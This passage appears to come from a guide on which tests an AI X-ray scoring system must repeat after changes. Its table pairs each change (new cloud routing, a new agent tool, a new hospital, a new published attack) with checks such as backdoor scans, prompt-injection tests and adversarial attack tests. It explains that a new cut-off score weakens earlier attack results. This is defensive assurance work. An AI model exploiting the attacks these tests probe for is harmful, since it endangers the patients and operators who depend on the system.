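| New batching or routing at the cloud host | Comparison with reference outputs on the live service | Backdoor scans and data records |
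| New tool or permission for an agent | Prompt-injection tests and tests of the limits on its actions | Accuracy on unchanged tasks without the tool |
| New patient group, camera or hospital | Accuracy, lost flags, attack tests on the new images and the estimate of harm | Tests of the file's signature |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the system and its defences | Accuracy and platform comparison |
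| Incident or unexplained alert | Reproduction of the failure on the logged version, then the test that should have caught it | Depends on the cause |

A new cut-off score affects the attack tests, even though it looks like the smallest change in the table. If an attack stopped as soon as an X-ray's score fell below 50, the company can't tell whether the attacker could have pushed the score below 40. The platform comparison is easier to update, because the company can apply the new cut-off to the scores it has already saved.

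Repeating every test after every change would discourage useful updates, including security fixes. The company and its assessor can agree in advance which changes need only a short test, an arrangement similar to a predetermined change control plan in the United States. If the system fails the short test, the company runs the full set.
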